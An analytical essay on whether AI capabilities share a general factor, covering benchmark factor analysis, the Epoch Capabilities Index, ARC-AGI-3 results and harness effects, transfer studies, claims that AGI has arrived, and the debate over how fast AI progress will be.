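| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall after early 2024 as specialisation. Until then, most companies improved their models the same way, by training larger networks on more text, and the models got better at everything together. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, then gained more on hard mathematics and science than on factual recall.

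This may be right, but there is little evidence for it. Four models are too few to test for a second dimension on four benchmarks, as Krakauer acknowledges. In the periods with enough models, the test found no second dimension beyond what shuffled scores would produce.

The comparison between the two middle periods, with seven models in each, is somewhat better. Across all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.90 to about 0.71. But with only seven models, two tests with a true correlation of 0.90 would often show a measured correlation anywhere from 0.46 to 0.99, so chance could account for much of the difference.

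The tests were also becoming too easy. Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops separating models once the best ones score above about 90%. When several models score between 90% and 95%, their order is partly luck, and luck on one test does not correlate with luck on another. The general factor could therefore appear to weaken even if the abilities were as closely linked as before.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the first component from the scores. Afterwards, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces a figure like this. The five tests have almost equal weights, so removing the first component is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about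 zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. If the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation for k tests is about −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five tests.

The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These correlations suggest some narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, though the evidence again comes from only 19 models.

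### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale. It compares models even when they have no useful test in common. This may be true of a model from 2023 and one from 2026, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for joining the tests together.

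The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, one with a difficulty of 150 and the other with a difficulty of 170:

| Model's capability | Expected score, difficulty 150 | Expected score, difficulty 170 |
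|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 88% | 50% |

A model that scores 73% on the easier test and another that scores 27% on the harder one are therefore equally capable, even if neither has taken the other's test. Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores, relying on models that have taken several of the tests. According to Epoch AI, the original work covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

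The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian method, which calculates how probable each possible set of capabilities is. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch AI made the change to estimate uncertainty better and compare models directly. For example, Astra has a 72% chance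 of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. On the S-shaped curve, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so whoever fits the curve has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. In the example above, replacing a perfect score on the easier test with 99% implies a capability of about 196, while replacing it with 99.9% implies 219. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version of the ECI depends noticeably on this choice.

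Distances can also change when benchmarks do. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to estimate how fast AI of a given quality was getting cheaper. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (its correlation with the original was 0.998). But it changed the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. People who use an index to look for jumps in AI progress have the same problem, because they identify jumps by the distances between scores.

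The index describes each model with one number, which Epoch AI admits is too simple. If mathematical and programming ability were unrelated, the index would still give each model a number, but that number would predict scores on both poorly. Epoch AI found that the index's predictions were very close to the real scores, which is evidence that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models.

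### Claudiness

Epoch AI looked for further dimensions by applying principal component analysis to the scores behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight results. The first component captured about half of the variation, well below Krakauer's 90%, and all its main weights were positive. The lower share may be because the benchmarks were more varied, ranging from science questions to computer games and mechanical design. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from similar models.

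The second component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", was only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Later models show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) uses separate versions of the index for the two subjects, and finds that most generations of Claude do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general score would predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

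OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scored higher in mathematics than in software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, with a general score of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but beat Astra at software engineering with 167.

Anthropic has put particular effort into programming agents, but this did not also make its models outstanding at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that developers have to work on abilities one by one. These differences are small compared with the overall trend, however. Astra's scores in the two subjects were six points apart, while the record on the general index has risen by at least 44 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even a model that is relatively weak at mathematics is usually far better at it than any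 model from two years earlier.

### A perfect correlation without transfer

A general factor does not require transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Suppose a company releases one model a year and trains two skills on separate data, with no transfer between them. Its models score (20, 30), (50, 60) and (80, 90). The three points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 and the first component captures all of the variation. Yet if the company had stopped training the second skill after the first year, the first would have improved just as much, and the scores would have been (20, 30), (50, 30) and (80, 30).

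The effect of time is easier to see with two companies. Each year they have the same budget, but one puts more of it into the first skill and the other more into the second:

| Year | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25 | 15, 35 |
| 2 | 55, 55 | 45, 65 |
| 3 | 85, 85 | 75, 95 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the skills is 0.92. Within any one year it is −1, because the company that is better at the first skill is always worse at the second. The overall correlation hides this trade-off because both skills improve over time.

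Real benchmark data contain a strong time trend. Epoch AI points out that METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Krakauer removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted, which was 47% to 72% of the variation. All ten pairs of tests still correlated positively, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation. So the general factor doesn't only reflect newer models being better.

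But controlling for release date does not control for differences in size and budget. Two models can come out in the same month even though one cost a hundred times as much to train. That model will probably be better at both chemistry and coding, whether or not the two skills have anything in common.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Companies all train their models on much the same internet text, which covers both law and biology, so a model that learns more of this text will know more about both. Its scores in the two subjects would rise together even if law and biology occupied entirely separate parts of the network. The correlation would come from some models learning more of the text than others, because the similarity between models does not by itself produce one.

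Companies also work on many abilities at the same time, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world. Epoch AI says that benchmark scores would look roughly the same there as in its "deep" world, where a single ability underlies the others. AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas the early large language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict ordinary web text. If the contingent picture is right, models can keep improving at everything for as long as companies can pay for the data and computing, but training for one ability will do little to improve the others.

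### What the benchmarks leave out

As with human tests, a general factor reflects only the tests used to derive it. Most of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch AI's first component involve mathematics, science, coding or reasoning puzzles, which plausibly draw on some of the same skills. One way to test the deep view would be to see whether a benchmark for something very unusual follows the general factor. Epoch AI would like to see this done, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when companies don't disclose its training data.

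Benchmarks with different names can also test similar things. The ADeLe Team, which wants to replace average scores with detailed profiles, checked whether 14 benchmarks measured what their designers intended. The abilities the designers claimed to test overlapped by at most 40% with those the questions required, and nine benchmarks had no overlap. For example, a test of reasoning about time might depend mostly on knowledge of history. Scores on two benchmarks in different categories may therefore correlate because both require the same knowledge.

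A weakness that all models share is harder to notice. Suppose every model scores 2% on tasks that require remembering last month's work. Because the scores don't vary, they contribute nothing to any component, and the general factor can be just as strong even though every model lacks a major ability. Language models can therefore have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, if they are all uneven in the same way. The ADeLe Team argues instead that these two claims are inconsistent.

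A high index score also does not guarantee competence at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models some of the tasks its own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models in the title, which were at the top of its index.

### Attempts to separate the causes

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from the general factor. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that when researchers apply the psychologists' methods to language models without accounting for size, the largest factor they find is often little more than a stand-in for size. Humans have no equivalent, since nobody can make a person with ten times as many neurons as another.

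Computer scientists can predict a model's performance from its size, or from principal components of its existing scores, but these methods treat the scores as exact. Some of the variation in those scores is measurement error, caused, for example, by wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key.

Kearns combined the two approaches in a three-level model, in which an AI system's size influences a set of abilities and those abilities influence its benchmark scores, with some error. On results from a large public leaderboard, this model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model did, after accounting for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the method based on principal components.

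This suggests that much of the general factor in that dataset came from comparing large models with small ones. It does not explain why size helps with so many things. A larger network may have room for more separate skills, or it may be better at finding methods that work for many tasks. Only the second would be a general ability in the sense that the argument from chimpanzees depends on.

The ADeLe Team avoids factor analysis. It argues that the method suits humans because their abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, but that neither is true of AI. This could explain why studies disagree about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found one. Epoch AI later found two.

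The team instead begins with a list of 18 abilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. It rates how much of each ability a question demands, then uses a model's successes and failures to work out the level of demand the model can handle for each ability. The resulting profile does not depend on which other models are in the sample, unlike a model's value on Epoch AI's index.

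The researchers tested these profiles by predicting which questions 15 language models would get right. They measured how often a question the model got right had been given a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on kinds of task that had not been used to build them, only slightly lower than on familiar kinds. The models were fairly old, with OpenAI's o1 among the newest.

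If 18 abilities are enough to predict success on new kinds of task, those tasks must have much in common. But the profiles describe finished models, so they cannot show whether training one ability would have improved the others. To test that, developers would have to train a model on one kind of task and measure how it does on the rest. NVIDIA did something close to this when it trained in a single environment, and scores on other benchmarks fell severely. This does not rule out a shared ability, because narrow training can overwrite skills a model already has, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can only make a model better at everything at once.

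## How AI systems do on unfamiliar tasks

High scores on familiar kinds of task cannot show whether a model could learn an unfamiliar kind, which is the ability that matters most in the argument from chimpanzees. The best-known attempt to test this ability is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019 to accompany his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans do.

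### From grids to games

In the first version, each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers helps little. The puzzles also require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects persist, so wide reading should give no advantage. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, two people tried the first version's private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%.

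The second version used the same format but combined several rules in one puzzle. Two to ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what it controls, what each action does and how to win. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, ARC Prize keeps 55 for its own tests of AI models, and another 55 are for a competition.

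The scoring measures how quickly a player learns. If people who finish a level typically need h actions and the AI needs a, its score for the level is

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that people finish in 10 actions and an AI finishes in 100, for which the AI scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking doesn't lower the score, because only moves in the game count.

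Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes steady improvement look abrupt. Suppose four successive models need 8, 4, 2 and 1 times as many actions as people. Each new model halves the number of actions, but the scores are 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%, so about three-quarters of the increase comes in the last step.

### The record

Progress on the first version was slow for years. The winner of the 2020 competition scored 20%. Developers then made language models more than 10,000 times larger, but by early 2024 the record was still about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. It reached 55.5% later that year, and several models now score 98.5%. On the second version, the best competition score rose from 24% in December 2025 to 91.25% a year later, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

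The third version, ARC-AGI-3, lasted about six months. Semafor reported that Chollet said at its release that even the top models scored below 1%, and that a rapid rise would mean real progress towards AGI. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember.

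| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Models a little behind the leaders do far worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a programming-contest rating that few people reach, scored 3.3% in September, and an updated model scored 5.8% in October. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the second version of the benchmark but 7.8% on the third. So excelling at programming contests or grid puzzles did not by itself make a model good at unfamiliar games, at least under the standard harness.

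### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for every setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. Astra hardly needs to reason before each move when it has that memory, but the amount of reasoning makes a large difference under the standard harness, perhaps because the model has to work out much of the game again every time.

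In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Bigio and Sanders complain that the benchmark's official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped its oldest observations once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

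According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to make comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes both figures, but still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical and attributes the difference to the software around the model.

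That goes too far, because the software supplied no knowledge of the games. It let the model remember its own thoughts, as every human player can, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The 62.7% is still useful as a narrower measure of how well the model can judge what to write down for a reader who will remember nothing else. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that measure, but slightly behind when both keep their reasoning.

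Other harnesses handle more of the problem-solving. Towards AI describes one that a team at Duke University built for a single game. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the relevant intelligence came from the team. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% with a general agent system built by NVIDIA, compared with about 30% for the model alone. However, the 100% was only on the public games, which anyone can study while designing the software.

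The Next Web is right that comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes two set-ups. Under the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. That is still a very large improvement, and no change of memory settings can explain it.

### What Astra's result says about learning

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need to solve the games. At maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected that AI would eventually solve the games but only after much more exploration than people need. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public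 games, because many people are slower than the baseline or don't finish.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns. It invented a shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the moves it planned. When ARC Prize also let it write programs, it built tools as it went. In a maze with guards, for example, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where patrols would go.

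But people are much cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it.

The result is harder to interpret under Chollet's own definition, which divides by everything a system knew beforehand. The scoring counts only experience inside the game, so a model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same credit as one that had never seen any. The leading companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to know which of these two models Astra is more like. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version. That is higher than the previous year's winning score on the private puzzles. Few people would call such a small model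 a general intelligence, so preparation for this kind of puzzle can evidently substitute for some of the ability the puzzles are meant to measure.

Preparation probably doesn't fully explain Astra's results. ARC Prize had not published the games Astra solved, and each has its own rules, so even a well-practised player has to work them out. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that works out the rules using an open model on a single graphics processor. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs. Its weights do not change in response to the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, so a model with fixed weights can learn a good deal in a few hours if it keeps good notes.

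ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games are small and fully predictable, and each has a definite goal. A new employee, by contrast, often has to find out which goals matter from colleagues who disagree, and may not learn for months whether a decision was right.

### Whether training on one subject improves others

To measure transfer, researchers train a model on one subject and test it on others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) did this for mathematics. It first compared more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved as much in other subjects.

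The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also got better at other kinds of task. The copies trained on demonstrations often got worse at those other tasks, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

A likely reason is that demonstrations push a model towards someone else's way of writing, word by word, even where its own would have worked. Reinforcement learning only strengthens the model's own successful attempts, so it is less likely to change anything else. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation, since the models trained on demonstrations had changed much more internally.

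The kind of demonstrations used in training matters as well as the method. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared several ways of training models on mathematics and tested the models on five mathematical and eight other reasoning benchmarks. More pretraining on mathematical text helped somewhat with the other benchmarks. Demonstrations with short solutions helped little and often made performance worse. Long demonstrations, in which the solver checks and corrects its own work, improved reasoning in other subjects, and so did reinforcement learning.

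So the habit of working through a problem slowly and noticing mistakes may carry over to other tasks more than the mathematics itself. It is useful for many tasks, including ones no developer thought of, and is much closer to general intelligence than a store of theorems. It presumably helps less with tasks that depend on recalling facts or recognising what is in a picture.

Even weak transfer could matter if developers train on enough kinds of task. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and training on each raises a model's score on that kind by one point and on every other kind by a hundredth of a point. If the effects simply add up, the model's score on each kind rises by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11 points, of which about 10 come from training on the other kinds. Its score on a kind of task it was never trained on would rise by 10 points. With no transfer, its score would rise by one point on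 each trained kind and not at all on the new one, so broad training would select for breadth without making the model any better at unfamiliar tasks.

These two studies used small models, and current systems get far more reinforcement learning on far more subjects. The studies also measured transfer between existing skills, not whether training in mathematics makes a model quicker to learn a new occupation. NVIDIA found that reinforcement learning can damage other abilities when the training is narrow enough.

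### Humans and AI models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number, which works reasonably well for comparing models with one another but not for comparing them with people. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent this difference, because whoever has the higher number should do better on every benchmark.

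A September 2026 extension of the index therefore rates each person or model on four abilities, which each benchmark weights differently. For example, suppose a person is rated 3 for abstract puzzles and 0 for science, and a model is rated 1 and 3. The person leads by 3 to 1 on a benchmark that depends only on puzzles, and the model leads by 3 to 0 on one that depends only on science.

| Ability | Leading models compared with people, late August 2026 |
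|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Long practical tasks | About level with a skilled non-specialist |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody has run them on recent models |

Models' lead over people on science tests partly reflects how the tests work. The tests reward knowing a little about every part of a field, which no scientist does. Models have been ahead on this scale since 2023, but they haven't been better scientists than people that whole time.

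The other comparisons are less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so the data alone did not determine a single set of scales. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new versions of a model are usually better than old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the leading models below the average person on abstract puzzles. The analysis also predates GPT-6 Astra, so its forecast that models would reach expert level on this scale by spring 2027 may already be too cautious.

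### First-rate mathematics and ordinary work

The contrast was sharpest in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, but scored 7.8% on games that members of the public can work out in an afternoon. Much of that weakness came from the harness, and the next model removed most of the rest within two months. Models have also advanced in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the subject.

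OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. The model also scored 57.9% on a test of command-line work and 41.4% on one of office automation. These percentages can't be compared directly because each benchmark's writers choose its difficulty, and 41% might be excellent if skilled people got 45%. However, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's tasks against a human standard, and neither model met it.

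In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He expected it to perform best where answers can be verified. This fits developers' preference for training tasks that a computer can grade. Uneven ability shows which selection pressures shaped a system, but it doesn't prove that the system lacks general intelligence, since human ability is uneven too.

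Learning on the job is the weakness most relevant to the comparison with humans. Current models' weights still don't change during use, though with good notes models can now learn an unfamiliar game in hours. But much of what a person learns from a year in a job is hard to put in notes, such as a feel for which customers will complain. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Epoch AI's trial lasted long enough to test whether models can learn this kind of thing.

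### Claims that AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the beginning of "the AGI era" and said "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived. Huang had already said so in the spring, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so his earlier claim cannot have depended much on the models' ability to learn unfamiliar games. A comment in *Nature* had argued in February that AI had reached human-level intelligence.

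The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with many proposed tests, and found that Astra had never been directly evaluated on several dimensions of general intelligence. Under one of the proposals, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, success at eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

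The society also warns against crediting one system with what several can do. A company's models may together be able to do nearly everything without any one of them being able to. For example, an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra formalised and checked it.

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. EconoTimes points out that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, so Brockman's statement lacked the most obvious evidence for it.

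Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that the first large language models were already AGI because they could do an open-ended range of things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, a system can be general without being highly capable, which makes the claim about 2026 much less dramatic.

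Joscha Bach, who was also working on AGI long before companies adopted the term, told Musser the opposite. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. Humans don't fully meet that standard either, but they learn from far less text than any language model. Brockman's claim is defensible if generality means breadth, though the results on ordinary work count against it. If generality means learning efficiently from little prior experience, Astra's performance in the games is the best evidence so far that AI is approaching it, but Astra's enormous prior training leaves the claim unproven.

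## What the premise implies for the speed of AI progress

Suppose that steps 3 and 4 are simply true, so that developers optimise AI for generality and evolution never did that for apes. People have drawn at least four conclusions from this about the speed of AI progress:

| Conclusion | Who argues for it | What we should then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever people select for improves smoothly | Paul Christiano | Useful AI arrives in steps, and weaker systems matter first |
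| The human case drops out, and AI is like other technologies | AI Impacts | A large jump is unlikely, because large jumps are rare |
| A small change of design can have wide effects, whatever the target | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Weaker systems matter little until somebody finds such a change |
| Evolution did not optimise even humans for science | Rob Bensinger | AI overtakes people at science early, while still worse at other things |

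### Smooth progress as the default

The first part of Christiano's conclusion is that the human leap is weak evidence about AI, because evolution had not been selecting for technology. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argues that the more probable this explanation was to begin with, the less we can learn from the leap about intelligence itself.

Suppose we start with a 10% chance that intelligence naturally comes in leaps, in which case something like the human leap was bound to happen. Suppose also that if intelligence does not naturally come in leaps, a change in what evolution selected for would still have produced one half the time. Learning that the leap happened then raises the 10% only to 18% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)). But if such a change would have produced a leap only 5% of the time, the 10% rises to 69%. So how strongly the human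 leap suggests that intelligence naturally comes in leaps depends on how easily a change in selection could have produced it by itself.

The second part is that AI will become more useful at a steady rate because developers aim for usefulness. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano notes that circumstances were different for evolution and then falls back on an intuition that things normally go smoothly. Yudkowsky has a point, because evolution's different target weakens the evidence for a leap but adds no evidence for steady progress. The obvious place to look for that evidence is the history of technology.

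### How rare jumps are

By 2020, AI Impacts had verified about five cases in which a single advance brought more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. It considered only measures that people naturally use and want to improve, which helps Christiano's case because those are the measures people optimise for.

The count leaves out the first item of any new kind. When a company makes its first scooter, its total goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but not very interesting. Someone who expects a leap could object that AGI will also be the first of its kind. AI Impacts replies that anything important enough to transform the economy should also show up in some older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that large jumps in such measures are rare.

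In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo doubts that most technologies are a fair comparison for AI. AI depends directly on computing power, which has been getting exponentially cheaper, and few other fields depend so directly on such a resource. Ngo suggests comparing AI with fields that rely on DNA sequencing instead.

Developers can also overlook good ideas, as most AI researchers did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. Christiano's argument depends on both being true, so on these figures it has at most a 30% chance of being right.

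### An insight that comes late

Cheaper computing could make AI progress steadier or more uneven. If computing power and insight are substitutes, steady growth in computing power keeps progress going in years when nobody has a good idea. If they are complements, each makes the other more valuable, so an idea that would once have brought a small improvement brings a large one if it is found after computing power has grown.

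An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose computing power triples every year, and a researcher finds an insight either early, with 10,000 units of computing available, or late, with 10 billion. The table gives the size of the jump in years of progress at the old rate, for three kinds of insight:

| What the insight does | Found early | Found late |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the equivalent of 10,000 units | 0.6 years | Almost nothing |
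| Makes every unit do the work of three | 1 year | 1 year |
| Raises performance from C^0.5 to C^0.6, where C is computing power | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |

In the bottom right corner, performance rises from 100,000 to 1 million, which would otherwise have taken 100 times as much computing. Late insights are worth more years than early ones only if they change how much each further increase in computing adds to performance. Simple multiplication, as in the middle row, is not enough.

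Ngo's best guess is that insight and computing used to be substitutes, when researchers wrote a lot of their own knowledge into programs. They may now be complements, because researchers mostly use insights to get more out of computing. A jump of 4.2 years of progress would not count as large by AI Impacts' standard, but it would be enormous in AI, since four years ago OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4.

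### Nearly the same brain, much less impact

Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano does not depend on what evolution was selecting for. He argues that an almost complete design can be much less useful than a complete one. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but not 10% of the human impact on the world, though the 95% is a figure of speech and not a measurement. He adds that apes don't drive cars with ten times as many accidents as people, and that no chimpanzee spaceship has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also can't think of a forerunner of Amazon that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

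In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he gives three reasons why the same could happen with AI:

- Ideas don't add up evenly. A system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights may have much less than 95% of the ability. AlphaGo used little that was new, yet it played Go far better than earlier trends suggested.
- The world has thresholds of its own. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if testing and approval still take months.
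- An AI that can improve its own design may quickly leave its predecessors behind.

The first reason is about how a design turns into ability, and the second is about how ability turns into impact. The evidence from human evolution supports the second better. Human brains tripled in size through a series of intermediate species. *Homo erectus* probably had a neuron count about halfway between a chimpanzee's and a modern human's, and the stone tools of its time were also of intermediate complexity. It had something like intermediate abilities, but it did not have an intermediate impact, such as building a small power plant.

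There may be a possible change to AI designs that would have wide effects, whatever developers are aiming for. But their aims affect what they find before they reach it. Similarly, a breeder who rewards every slight gain in usefulness will keep half-useful animals that natural selection would not have favoured. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, since he thinks gradient descent is somewhat more likely to produce systems that are broadly useful before they are deeply intelligent.

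### Overtaking people early

Bensinger's conclusion is more about when AI will matter than how abruptly. If evolution did not optimise humans for science or engineering, people are probably not very good at either compared with what is possible. AI may then overtake them sooner than expected, and "human level" is a poor marker for when AI starts to transform the world. Christiano has similarly said in an interview that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outdo humans at them.

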